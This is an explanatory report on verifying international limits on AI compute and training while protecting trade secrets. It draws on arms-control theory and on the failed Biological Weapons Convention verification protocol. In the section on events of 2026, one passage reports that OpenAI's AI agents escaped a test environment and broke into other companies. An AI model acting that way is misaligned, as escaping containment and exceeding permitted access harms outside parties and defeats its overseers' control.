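# Can compute and training agreements be verified without exposing commercial secrets?

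## What an AI agreement would have to prove, and what developers need to keep secret

In arms control, verification is how one party to an agreement judges whether another is complying. Proposals to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) also need verification, because few states or companies would hold back if their rivals could continue in secret. The party being checked is the prover, and the party checking is the verifier; in a mutual agreement, each side is both. The verifier needs access to check compliance, but that access can also reveal a lot of unrelated information. Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 partly because of this problem. An AI agreement would face it too, because the companies that build the most capable models guard them closely and governments increasingly treat them as a matter of national security.

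### Compute, training and weights

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text, images or practice tasks through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Fine-tuning is a later, usually smaller round of training that shapes the model's behaviour. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a customer's question. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it.

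In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) name three ingredients of a model: data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the work that AI chips do, which engineers measure in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or in chip-hours. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second will perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days of continuous work, using 24 million chip-hours. A thousand such chips would need nearly three years to do the same work.

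Most proposals for checking an AI agreement start with the chips, because they are easier to track than data or algorithms. A developer can copy data and algorithms in seconds and can hardly prove afterwards that no copy exists. Chips sit in large buildings that draw a lot of power, and very few factories make them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, the compute used to train the leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Harack and colleagues note that the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make them. A government can also withhold chips, which it cannot do with a published algorithm.

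### A reference agreement

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China in *Proving the Negative* (2026). The two countries would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covers. Carrying out such a run undeclared or unmonitored would be a violation. National law would oblige AI developers, cloud companies and the operators of large computing clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A technical secretariat under joint control would receive narrow reports of chip use and compare them with lists of chips and other evidence. If it found discrepancies, it would ask for managed access (a visit under rules that let the site cover sensitive things).

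This agreement only warns each side of what the other is about to attempt, and neither has to stop at any level of capability. Daley chose it as a case in which both rivals might see a benefit, but acknowledges that they might not. A state that expects a short lead in AI to become permanent has no reason to announce its training runs. The two-party form is also a simplification, because other countries host relevant chips and cloud services.

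Under such an agreement, the prover has to show that its declared runs are what it says they are and that there are no others. The second claim is much harder to prove. A state can show that it has a capability by using it, but to show that it has no hidden project, it would have to account for every place where one could be. The limited number of chips helps because, as Harack and colleagues point out, the more of its chip time a country can account for, the less is left over for a forbidden run. The accounting has to include small jobs, since a developer might split one large run into a thousand pieces. It also has to be quick, because evidence that arrives after the model is finished and someone has copied the weights is too late to warn the other side.

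Compute is only a rough proxy for what the parties really care about, which is what the models can do. Better algorithms let a developer get a stronger model from a run that stays under the limit. Models that reason at length before answering gain new abilities from extra compute at inference, with no new training run to declare. Daley accepts both points and defends training compute only as a near-term indicator. NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, goes further and calls it a category error to treat AI as a kind of weapon that states can count and cap. On this view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the inputs to it (compute, chip factories, talent, energy), for which nobody has ever built arms control machinery. That is a fair account of the history, but it leaves open whether such machinery could be built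 now.

### What each side would want to hide

Different parties would benefit from different secrets held by the prover. A competitor wants information that would save it money or time. A rival state wants the same information for its own companies, and also wants to know the prover's strengths and weaknesses.

| Secret | What a verifier could learn from it | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The complete model, ready to run | A competitor, which gets the product without the cost of training; a rival state, which gets the capability |
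| Code and training methods | How the developer gets more out of each unit of compute | A competitor; also a rival state, whose own developers could then train stronger models under the same limit |
| Training data | Which sources the developer uses and in what mixture | Chiefly a competitor |
| Customer traffic | Who the customers are, how much they use, and what they typed | A competitor, for the business figures; a rival state's intelligence service, for the contents |
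| How a cluster is used | The timing of experiments, the split between research and sales, outages | A competitor, which can guess at coming products; a rival state, which can estimate how fast the country could mobilise its compute |
| Military and intelligence work | Which sites do it, on how many chips, and where those chips are | A rival state |

The use of a cluster looks the least sensitive of these, and it is also what a compute agreement most directly covers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing jobs for auditors, and include a mock-up of the log. One entry is a research job of 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, with the name of the employee who ran it, the training script and a numbered version of the data mixture. The mock-up also includes a model with "preview" in its name. A competitor who saw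 a few weeks of such a log would know what the company was about to release, roughly when, and which employees to try to hire.

Reducing the log to totals protects secrets less than one might expect. Daley argues that a series of totals can still reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that a pattern of outages can show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival can combine these figures with satellite pictures, power consumption, job advertisements and publications. It can also store them and analyse them again in five years with better AI, so a cautious prover has to allow for inferences that nobody can draw yet.

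Commercial and military secrets do not always need the same protection. Harack and colleagues expect that a method good enough to reassure armies and intelligence agencies would in most cases protect companies as well. That seems right for weights or customer data. They also say that the location of chips matters much more to a military, which might have to defend them, than to a business. Release schedules can matter more to a business, which will object to disclosing them even when a military may not.

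### Why access is hard to grant

Political scientists had a theory of this conflict before anyone applied it to AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms control deals are rare because letting the other side in to inspect is dangerous, even though a deal would leave both sides better off by sparing them the expense of arming. Inspectors who come to confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, cannot be enough, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors in if doing so were safe.

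They put this into a model with two states, one that may secretly arm and one that watches. Suppose first that the watcher has only its own spies and satellites. A deal can then hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. G is how much better off the cheater would be once armed than if the deal broke down, λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is what the cheater risks losing. S is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides the arms race, δ discounts the future, and the term in brackets is the chance that the cheating is exposed in that round. It is exposed if the arming succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons, or if the arming fails and the watcher detects it, which happens with probability τ. If λ and τ are both 0.1, the cheater runs a 19% risk of exposure in each round.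 If inspections raise τ to 0.8, the risk rises to 82%, which may be enough to make an unworkable deal workable.

The same inspections, however, give the inspecting state information that would help it against the inspected state in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman therefore require any deal to provide enough transparency to catch cheating, while keeping the inspected state secure enough that the inspecting state is not tempted to break the deal and use what it has learned. If a little transparency greatly reduces that security, no level of access meets both requirements.

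Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit their theory well. They argue that Iraq, although it had nothing to hide, obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, and the one fairly successful agreement covered large warships, which foreign spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Other scholars blame domestic politics for the rarity of arms control, but Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic hawks can block a deal only because the other side refuses the access that would satisfy them.

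The model assumes that a state that succeeds in arming is found out at once, which fits AI badly. A developer that finished a forbidden training run could keep the trained AI inside the building and use it quietly for research or intelligence work. Success would not reveal the violation, so the agreement would have to rely almost entirely on the verifier to detect cheating, whereas in the formula success also exposes it.

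The trade-off is harsher for some technologies than for others. Daley borrows a comparison between missile silos and fermenters from Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe. Silos are large, fixed and easy to tell from anything else. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccine or a biological weapon, and it may stand in a factory full of trade secrets. A training cluster resembles both. It is as conspicuous as a silo, but the same chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

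### What an inspector can see

Sending inspectors into a data centre should be fairly safe for the prover. Harack and colleagues say an inspector using only human senses would learn the building's layout, the number and type of machines and how cables connect them, which is roughly what the inspector came to check. They think it very unlikely that such a visit would reveal highly sensitive information, and they note that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at far more sensitive sites under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

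An inspector standing in the same room as a computer learns "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025). A rack of chips training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Satellites can show how big a data centre is but not what it is doing. Spies sometimes find out more, though not reliably, and a government that publishes what they found may expose the spies.

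So inspection alone can help establish which chips exist and how they are connected, but not what they computed. For that the verifier needs records from inside the machines, and those records contain the developers' secrets. Harack and colleagues nevertheless think this problem can be solved, because a check that revealed only compliance would involve no trade-off, and modern cryptography comes closer to such a check than anything the Cold War negotiators had. They judged in July 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules about data-centre computations, and that five years of serious effort would make it possible. The expert estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board varied more widely. For checks built into the chips, the optimists estimated two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought that checks useful between states were impossible. Daley regards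 it as conjecture that anyone can prove compliance without exposing secrets when the opponent is a major state.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No agreement of this kind is in force. The United States and China have begun to talk, but about a much smaller subject. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about AI (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). The passages from the two governments' announcements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) cover exchanging views on risks and benefits, but contain no limit on training and nothing to verify. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had started, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Later that month in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and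 Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work.

People inside the industry have also pressed for something stronger. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (AI research done by AI). They did not ask for a pause. They argue that society may need the option to gain time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the means of slowing down together do not exist. The signers include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists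 of OpenAI and Meta AI. By 4 August there were more than 1,300 signers, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (Gottheimer, 2026), a statement by a US congressman who backs the request.

The statement's timing was partly due to OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.

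Detailed proposals followed in the autumn. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls for companies to regularly publish how they divide their compute between research and serving customers, and for outside auditors to check the figures. The mock-up log from Dean and Larsen is part of the same plan. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat its basic version, and estimate that further measures could hold the error to about 6%.

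## Why the bioweapons treaty has no inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological weapons but gives its members no way to check that the others have given them up. Governments came closest to adding one in 2001, when negotiators in Geneva had a 218-page draft protocol (a supplementary treaty), but the United States rejected it. The draft would have sent international staff into vaccine plants and defence laboratories, so the negotiators faced many of the problems that an AI agreement would raise in data centres.

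### A ban that depends on intent

The convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Article I forbids members to develop, make or keep biological agents and toxins except in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, for example, but not to make a weapon. Analysts call this purpose-based rule the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings, explains in *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that it keeps the ban up to date because it also covers germs and toxins that nobody has discovered yet. Under this rule, however, finding anthrax bacteria in a laboratory is not enough to prove a violation.

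The treaty leaves the checking to its members. A state that suspects another can ask it for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members can veto an inquiry into their own conduct. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary states, ran a huge weapons programme despite these provisions. When anthrax broke out near a secret facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted to weapons work there only in 1992.

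That programme and Iraq's came to light at about the time governments agreed a Chemical Weapons Convention with inspections. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) says these events persuaded many governments to reopen the bioweapons treaty. Kenneth Ward, a harsh critic of the talks, was deputy head of the US delegation to them until February 2001.

In 1991 the United States blocked a proposal to start negotiating a verification protocol, arguing that no international body could verify compliance. It agreed only to a technical study by government experts, known as VEREX. In 1992 and 1993 the experts assessed 21 possible measures and reported that none would be enough alone, but some combinations could add to confidence. Ward calls the results vague and inconclusive, and says the study mainly gave supporters of a protocol something to do while they waited for American policy to change.

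US policy changed under President Clinton. According to Ward, the new administration still doubted that anyone could verify the ban but thought that more openness about biological work might deter violations. A special conference in September 1994 therefore set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding text. About 55 states took part, and every decision needed consensus. After six years their working draft ran to 343 pages, with square brackets around the many disputed passages. On 30 March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a shorter "composite text" that filled the gaps with his own compromises.

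### How the draft protocol would have worked

Under the chairman's text, each state would have declared certain sites every year: biodefence programmes, laboratories with the highest level of containment, vaccine plants, and some other sites that handled listed dangerous microbes or made biological products on a large scale. Most of a country's biological facilities would not have been declared. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, expected only tens of declared sites in a typical developed country in Europe. The three were British academics who had followed the talks closely and wanted them to succeed.

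A new international organisation would have analysed the declarations and visited a random selection of the sites. The draft capped all visits at 120 a year worldwide. The host government would have had two weeks' notice and decided what the visitors saw, and each visit would have lasted no more than two days. Ward recalls that the United States accepted random visits as a way to increase openness, not to confirm that declarations were correct. If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, the organisation would have asked about it in writing, then called a meeting, and if necessary sought a further visit.

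A member that suspected a violation could have asked for a field investigation, after an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease, or for an investigation of a particular facility, including an undeclared one. A facility investigation would have gone ahead only if a majority of the Executive Council, a committee of member states, voted for it. The investigators could then have stayed for up to 84 hours. Under managed access, the host could have covered equipment, put away papers or closed off a room, but it would then have had to try to answer the investigators' question another way.

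Pearson and colleagues set these provisions against what members already had, and the comparison is the best argument for the draft:

| Need | The convention alone | With the draft protocol |
|---|---|---|
| To learn which sites matter | Voluntary reports, patchy where states file them at all | Compulsory declarations, with measures against states that fail to submit them |
| To check those reports | Nothing | Analysis by permanent staff, random visits, and a procedure for clearing up doubts |
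| To look into an alleged attack | An investigation by the UN Secretary-General, if the state concerned invites one | A field investigation |
| To look inside a suspect facility | Nothing, beyond consultations or a complaint to the Security Council | A facility investigation |

Visits to any one site would still have been rare. Suppose fifty countries had declared thirty sites each, and all 120 annual visits had gone to checking declarations. Each declared site would have had an 8% chance of a visit in any one year, and about a one-in-three chance over five years. An undeclared site could have been visited only if another state had grounds to ask for an investigation.

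### Why a biological plant is hard to inspect

The main piece of equipment is the fermenter, a closed steel tank in which microbes grow in warm, stirred nutrient broth. A vaccine maker grows the microbe and then kills it, weakens it or extracts part of it. A weapons maker would grow it the same way but keep it dangerous. The tanks, pumps, filters and safety cabinets used through the growth stage may be identical. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists on the treaty increasingly think true verification may be impossible for this reason.

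Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for than biological ones. Their ingredients also have civilian uses, but for economic reasons only a limited number of plants make them, and those plants need recognisable equipment because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. The chemical treaty could therefore require states to declare every such plant and accept regular inspections. Any such plant left undeclared would look suspicious. There is no equivalent short list for biology, because almost any sizeable biological facility could in some circumstances do weapons work.

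Inspectors can't rely much on quantity either. Ward writes that a few kilograms of agent, well dispersed, could sicken or kill many thousands of people, and that the equipment to make it might fit in a single room. Microbes also multiply fast. A culture that doubles every hour grows a millionfold in twenty hours, as long as its food lasts. A state therefore doesn't need a stockpile that inspectors might find. It can keep a small starter culture and take over a legitimate factory once it has decided to attack. Ward estimates that it could then produce a substantial quantity within days. Before that decision, the state's intention may be almost the only illegal thing for inspectors to find.

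Afterwards, a plant can remove the evidence just as quickly. Drug manufacturers have to clean their tanks between batches so that one product doesn't contaminate the next. Modern plants do this without opening the equipment, using a "clean-in-place" system that pumps detergent, hot water and steam through the tanks and pipes. This routine cleaning takes hours and removes most of what an inspector's swab might have picked up. With two weeks' notice, a plant could do it many times over. Sampling also poses a risk to honest companies, because a test sensitive enough to recognise a weapons strain may also identify the strain a company's product depends on.

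Inspectors can still look for inconsistencies, such as more containment than the declared product needs or unexplained purchases. UN inspectors in Iraq made their breakthrough in 1995 partly through import records, which showed that the country had bought tens of tonnes of bacterial nutrient, far more than its hospitals could use. But the UN had imposed those inspections on a defeated country and they went on for years, whereas the draft protocol offered prearranged visits of two days at a time.

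### The American objections and the replies

The Ad Hoc Group met for its 24th session on 23 July 2001. Two days later Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, announced that the United States could not support the chairman's text, even with amendments. In a statement published in the State Department's International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001), he said the draft would do nothing to improve verification and would put both "national security and confidential business information at risk".

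Mahley argued that stricter rules would not have solved the verification problem. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible, which they thought most other countries would reject, and had concluded that even these would not yield useful, accurate or complete information. They estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, if not tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. The declared sites would be an almost random selection from these, and the visited sites a random selection from the declared ones. Most visits would go to the countries with the most biotechnology, which Mahley considered the least likely to cheat. He did not think any of this would deter a government set on having the weapons.

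Pearson and colleagues reply that the group's mandate, which the United States had helped to write, was to strengthen the convention and did not mention uncovering illicit activity. They think the protocol should be compared with the existing treaty, which provided for no visits at all. The declared sites would not be random, because the negotiators had picked the categories that mattered most. The protocol would also not have to deter anyone by itself, because it would be part of what they call a web of deterrence, along with controls on dangerous microbes, defences such as vaccines and protective equipment, and a firm international response to any use. A government weighing all of these together might decide that the weapons were not worth having.

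This reply meets only part of the objection. Deterrence still requires some chance of getting caught, and Pearson and colleagues do not show that random visits would have provided much of one. Mahley himself had made a better argument in 1994, when he told the special conference that declarations would create an official benchmark against which other states could identify discrepancies. Once a state has to declare its large vaccine plants, an undeclared one is a breach. Showing that a plant was not declared is far easier than proving what it was for. However, this works only for the types of site that must be declared, and a weapons programme that fits into one room can avoid using them.

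The American case was mainly against the routine part of the scheme, the declarations and random visits, rather than investigations prompted by specific suspicion. Asked about such investigations later that day, Mahley said they might have some value if states could direct them at places of particular concern, but he did not think they would be effective within this protocol (*Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

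Biodefence was where the United States had most to lose. It had the largest programme that any participant had described, and information about such a programme helps an attacker, because a list of the germs a country can detect and treat also reveals which ones it cannot. Mahley said that the combined declarations on defence work and on listed microbes did not protect this information well enough. Yet the exemptions were wide enough for a violator to hide substantial work at sites it could legitimately leave undeclared. In his view, closing them would have made the risk to American secrets unacceptable. Coe and Vaynman later described this trade-off in general terms. The treaty faced the added difficulty that the state with the most secrets was also the one whose support it most needed.

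Pearson and colleagues note that in 1994 the United States proposed a regime that would cover both government and commercial facilities and include appropriate protection for sensitive national security information. In 1998 and 1999 it submitted detailed wording for the declarations on biodefence. It submitted about 16 of the negotiation's more than 450 working papers, compared with 78 from South Africa, and Pearson and colleagues find no sign in them that it rejected the basic approach. They add that the United States had often asked for weaker provisions, which would have made the draft less effective, and Mahley admitted that the text included several things his government had demanded. This record makes the final refusal look inconsistent, but it has less bearing on whether the declarations would have exposed something important, which outsiders could not judge without seeing the secrets.

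The commercial objection was that ordinary-looking facts about a factory can reveal business secrets. Mahley said that a plant's overall capacity reveals the size of its market and its potential profit, and that the layout of the production line can reveal what makes a company more efficient than its rivals. Firms would have to use the draft's safeguards extensively to protect so many details, and they still could not be sure what a trained visitor might infer. Using the safeguards could also raise suspicion, because a company that covers its equipment looks as if it has something to hide. If a competitor or hostile government made an unfounded accusation, the company would have to choose between revealing its secrets and remaining under suspicion. Even if it later cleared its name, its business would probably already have been harmed.

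According to Pearson and colleagues, the declarations would have required no confidential business information and would have burdened far fewer sites than the chemical treaty does. The visits were harder to design because the host would have decided what the visitors saw. A company could in principle have kept its secrets, but a visit controlled entirely by the host proves little. Several governments had used trial visits to drug plants to test whether inspectors could learn enough without learning company secrets.

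Some delegations also gave industry reason to worry that the safeguards would not last. In the week of the American announcement, one delegation called confidential business information a concern of only a few advanced countries and asked the group to delete every reference to it, according to the statement published by International Information Programs. Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter. He said all US government agencies had assessed the draft and judged that it would not meet their security aims at an acceptable cost.

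### Would the talks have failed anyway?

Ward thinks the talks were doomed from the start because the states that agreed on the mandate in 1994 put incompatible goals into it, though many people blamed the United States alone for the collapse. Western governments wanted measures to promote compliance. Russia insisted on "definitions of terms and objective criteria". The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of developing countries that China joined in these talks, wanted action on Article X of the convention, which promises the exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Since everything required consensus, any of them could hold up the rest.

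Russia used its part of the mandate to propose amounts of each germ and toxin below which a facility would count as compliant. Because a biological weapon can be grown from a small sample, these thresholds would have made the early stages of a weapons programme legal. Russia also asked for definitions of more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon". An exasperated Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Russia first wanted only the Security Council, where it has a veto, to be able to authorise investigations. Later it proposed excluding evidence from defectors, and it opposed any investigation of suspicious outbreaks, the kind of inquiry that might have exposed Sverdlovsk. Ward suspects that Russia was protecting a programme that still existed.

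Other states had different reservations. China joined Russia in demanding that the group strike out investigations of outbreaks. China, India, Iran and Pakistan wanted compulsory consultations before any investigation, which would have given a violator time to clean up. Pakistan asked for the right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds. In 1999 the Non-Aligned Movement proposed that the organisation reduce its random visits whenever countries requested more technical-help visits than planned, which could have left no random visits in a busy year.

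The dispute over exports was the most bitter. Western countries refused to sell certain equipment to states they suspected of making weapons, and coordinated their refusals through an informal group called the Australia Group. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted to abolish it and let a panel of experts overrule individual refusals. To defend a refusal before the panel, the exporting country would have had to show that the buyer was violating the treaty, which would have meant revealing its intelligence and how it had obtained it. Ward's point applies to accusations generally, because a state that knows about a violation from a spy or an intercepted message may be unable to prove it without losing the source.

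Even the Western governments disagreed with one another. The European Union wanted a protocol modelled on the chemical weapons treaty, while American agencies argued among themselves from 1995 to 2000 about whether that model suited biology. Ward thinks this left the talks without the American leadership that earlier arms control treaties had depended on. On 4 May 2001 a group of states including China, Iran and Pakistan declared that wide differences remained and asked to return to the old draft, which had disputed text in brackets. Ward concludes that the chairman's compromise had already failed by July.

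There is good evidence against that conclusion. Pearson and colleagues report that in the two days before the American announcement, speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported the chairman's text as the basis for a final decision. Mahley also acknowledged that other delegations had judged the draft good enough. Still, supporting the text as a basis for a decision did not commit states to accepting it, and the demands about exports and industrial secrets came up again that week. The United States certainly ended the negotiation, but it is much less clear whether a treaty would otherwise have emerged with useful investigations and with Russia, China and Iran as members. The other governments never had to settle that question, because they could blame Washington after the American refusal.

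### The talks since 2022

The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so one country's refusal was enough to block an agreement. A number of delegates wanted to continue without the United States, but the group stopped meeting in August 2001. Verification did not seriously return to the agenda until 2022, when a review conference created a new Working Group on strengthening the convention. The Working Group covers seven topics, including compliance and verification, and also decides by consensus.

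The conference had encouraged the Working Group to finish by the end of 2025. CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that when the group met that December, the UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that failure would probably delay any new measures until 2028 at the earliest. The group did not finish. By the last afternoon, delegates had reached page 21 of a 29-page draft report and agreed on about half of it. In CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025), Guthrie complains that Iran repeatedly proposed amendments that no other delegation had supported in years of discussion. The annual meeting of all members followed and lasted only one day because Russia blocked its agenda.

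The share of the text that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, rose to 75% in February 2026 and to 93.5% after the August session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. A week before the August session, ministers from the two countries agreed to cooperate more closely in international forums and specifically mentioned this convention.

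They were not the only obstacle. In February the United States proposed that discussions of verification cover only Articles I and II, which contain the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Other delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X. In August the United States also raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Exports still divide the members much as they did in the 1990s. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes controls on transfers as deeply contested, with some states wanting easier access to technology and others insisting on the right to refuse it.

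The group's last scheduled session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026 in Geneva, according to the UN disarmament office's notice, *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*. The group's report is meant for the next review conference in 2027, whose dates members have not yet chosen. All the agreed paragraphs are provisional and lapse if delegates cannot accept the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told the August session that he remained optimistic, but that the whole process might implode without agreement. Some individual delegates have begun to discuss taking the work elsewhere, and Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons, as an obvious choice.

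Even success in December would not bring inspections. On verification, the draft report recommends that the 2027 conference set up another working group, open to all members, to discuss what measures might be possible and whether they should be legally binding. In 2026 governments are still negotiating the terms of that discussion, although in 2001 they were already arguing over how many hours an investigation team could spend inside a building.

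For a few months it looked as if AI might change this. On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was surprising because the United States had resisted verification since 2001. Russia called the idea brilliant, Fluegel reports. Specialists disagreed about how useful AI could be, but none expected it to close the verification gap alone. An AI system can search publications and trade records for hints of a hidden programme, but if it finds a suspicious fermenter, someone still has to determine what the owner intends to do with it, as they would after a human inspection.

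Little came of the announcement. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a commentary by a veteran observer of the treaty's meetings, notes that the president spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that the White House published no plan. The United States submitted no working paper on it to the December 2025 session. On 15 December it held a lunchtime event in Geneva, at which Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed possible uses of AI, including help with filling in the treaty's voluntary reports and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The speakers then avoided a question about how anyone could test such a system or keep confidence in it.

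### Six obstacles for any scheme

The history of the convention suggests six obstacles against which to test a scheme for verifying limits on AI:

1. Lookalike activity. Permitted and forbidden work use the same equipment, so that even a complete view of the equipment does not settle which of the two is going on.
2. Vanishing evidence. The prover can remove the traces before anyone arrives, or can do the forbidden work so quickly that there is little to find beforehand.
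3. Exposure of commercial secrets. Routine details such as capacity and layout help competitors, and hiding them takes away part of what the verifier came to see.
4. Exposure of state secrets. Checks can reveal a country's defences and weaknesses, and an accusation can reveal the spies or intercepts behind it.
5. False confidence and false alarms. A clean result may only mean that the verifier looked in the wrong place, while an honest party that protects its secrets can look guilty.
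6. Lack of political will. The states whose consent the scheme needs may include some that want to cheat, some that want a price for agreeing, and some that would rather have no checks than share the risks of having them.

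## Evidence on protecting secrets from drug plants, chemical plants and warhead checks

In 2001, the United States warned that inspections would expose business and security secrets. By then, other governments had held practice visits to vaccine makers and laboratories, and international inspectors were regularly going into chemical plants. Weapons scientists had also built instruments meant to check a nuclear warhead without revealing its design.

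### Trial visits to drug plants

During the bioweapons talks, countries other than the United States reported 12 trial visits to the kinds of site that the proposed protocol would have covered. Half involved more than one country or included foreign observers. According to Barbara Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction* (2001), every report concluded that visits would strengthen the treaty and that hosts could protect confidential information. Rosenberg led a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists and was urging Washington to accept the protocol.

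*The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson, 1997) describes three of the trials, which governments reported in 1996. Australian officials inspected a biotechnology company to see whether they could check a declaration without disturbing production. They asked for a random selection of the production records instead of all of them, and concluded that this protected the company's secrets. A British and Brazilian team visited the Instituto Butantan in São Paulo. Despite having little time on site, the team understood the work there much better after the visit, and reported no harm to commercial interests. Canada rehearsed a visit to one of its defence research establishments and found that comparing data from different sources was the best way to resolve discrepancies.

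The Australians' method, called random selective access, limits how much visitors see without letting the host choose what they see. Suppose a site has 40 rooms and the visitors may pick any ten on the spot. The other 30 stay closed, but a host with something illegal in one room runs a 25% risk that the visitors will pick it. With something illegal in two rooms, the risk that they will pick at least one is 44%. The host can't clean up only the rooms the visitors will see, because nobody knows in advance which ones they will pick.

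These results are encouraging, but the tests were fairly easy. The hosts had volunteered and had no weapons programme to hide, and the participants themselves judged that secrets were safe. In a harder test, a rival's engineers would have studied the visitors' notes to see what they could work out, and the hosts would have hidden a mock weapons programme for the visitors to find. Rosenberg herself thought any further trials would have to involve several countries, with special care taken to show they were unbiased.

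The United States submitted no official report of a trial. *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2024) quotes a 2010 account by Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, who recalled that US agencies had done enough work to show that other countries' proposals were unsatisfactory but had never made the effort to develop workable ones. After the talks collapsed, an editorial in the CBW Conventions Bulletin, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), called for joint trials at industrial and biodefence sites, with the draft protocol as a starting point, which would have given both sides some shared evidence.

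### What the drug companies feared

According to Rosenberg's *US Policy and the BWC Protocol* (2001), American companies worried most about protecting their microbes. A company may spend years breeding a strain that produces a drug in large amounts, and a competitor could grow as much of the strain as they wanted from one live sample. A vial of such a strain is worth about as much to a drug company as a copy of a model's weights is to an AI developer. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, opposed all routine visits and wanted strict conditions on any investigation.

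The negotiators had made large concessions to address these fears. *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol* (Dando, 1998) describes that year's draft, which would have limited a visiting team to four or six members. The team could have taken samples only if the company offered them, and the company's own staff would have analysed them. The host could have logged off computers and limited the angle from which visitors looked at a machine. The chairman's 2001 text went further and ruled out sampling on ordinary visits, a restriction that Rosenberg says the United States had insisted on.

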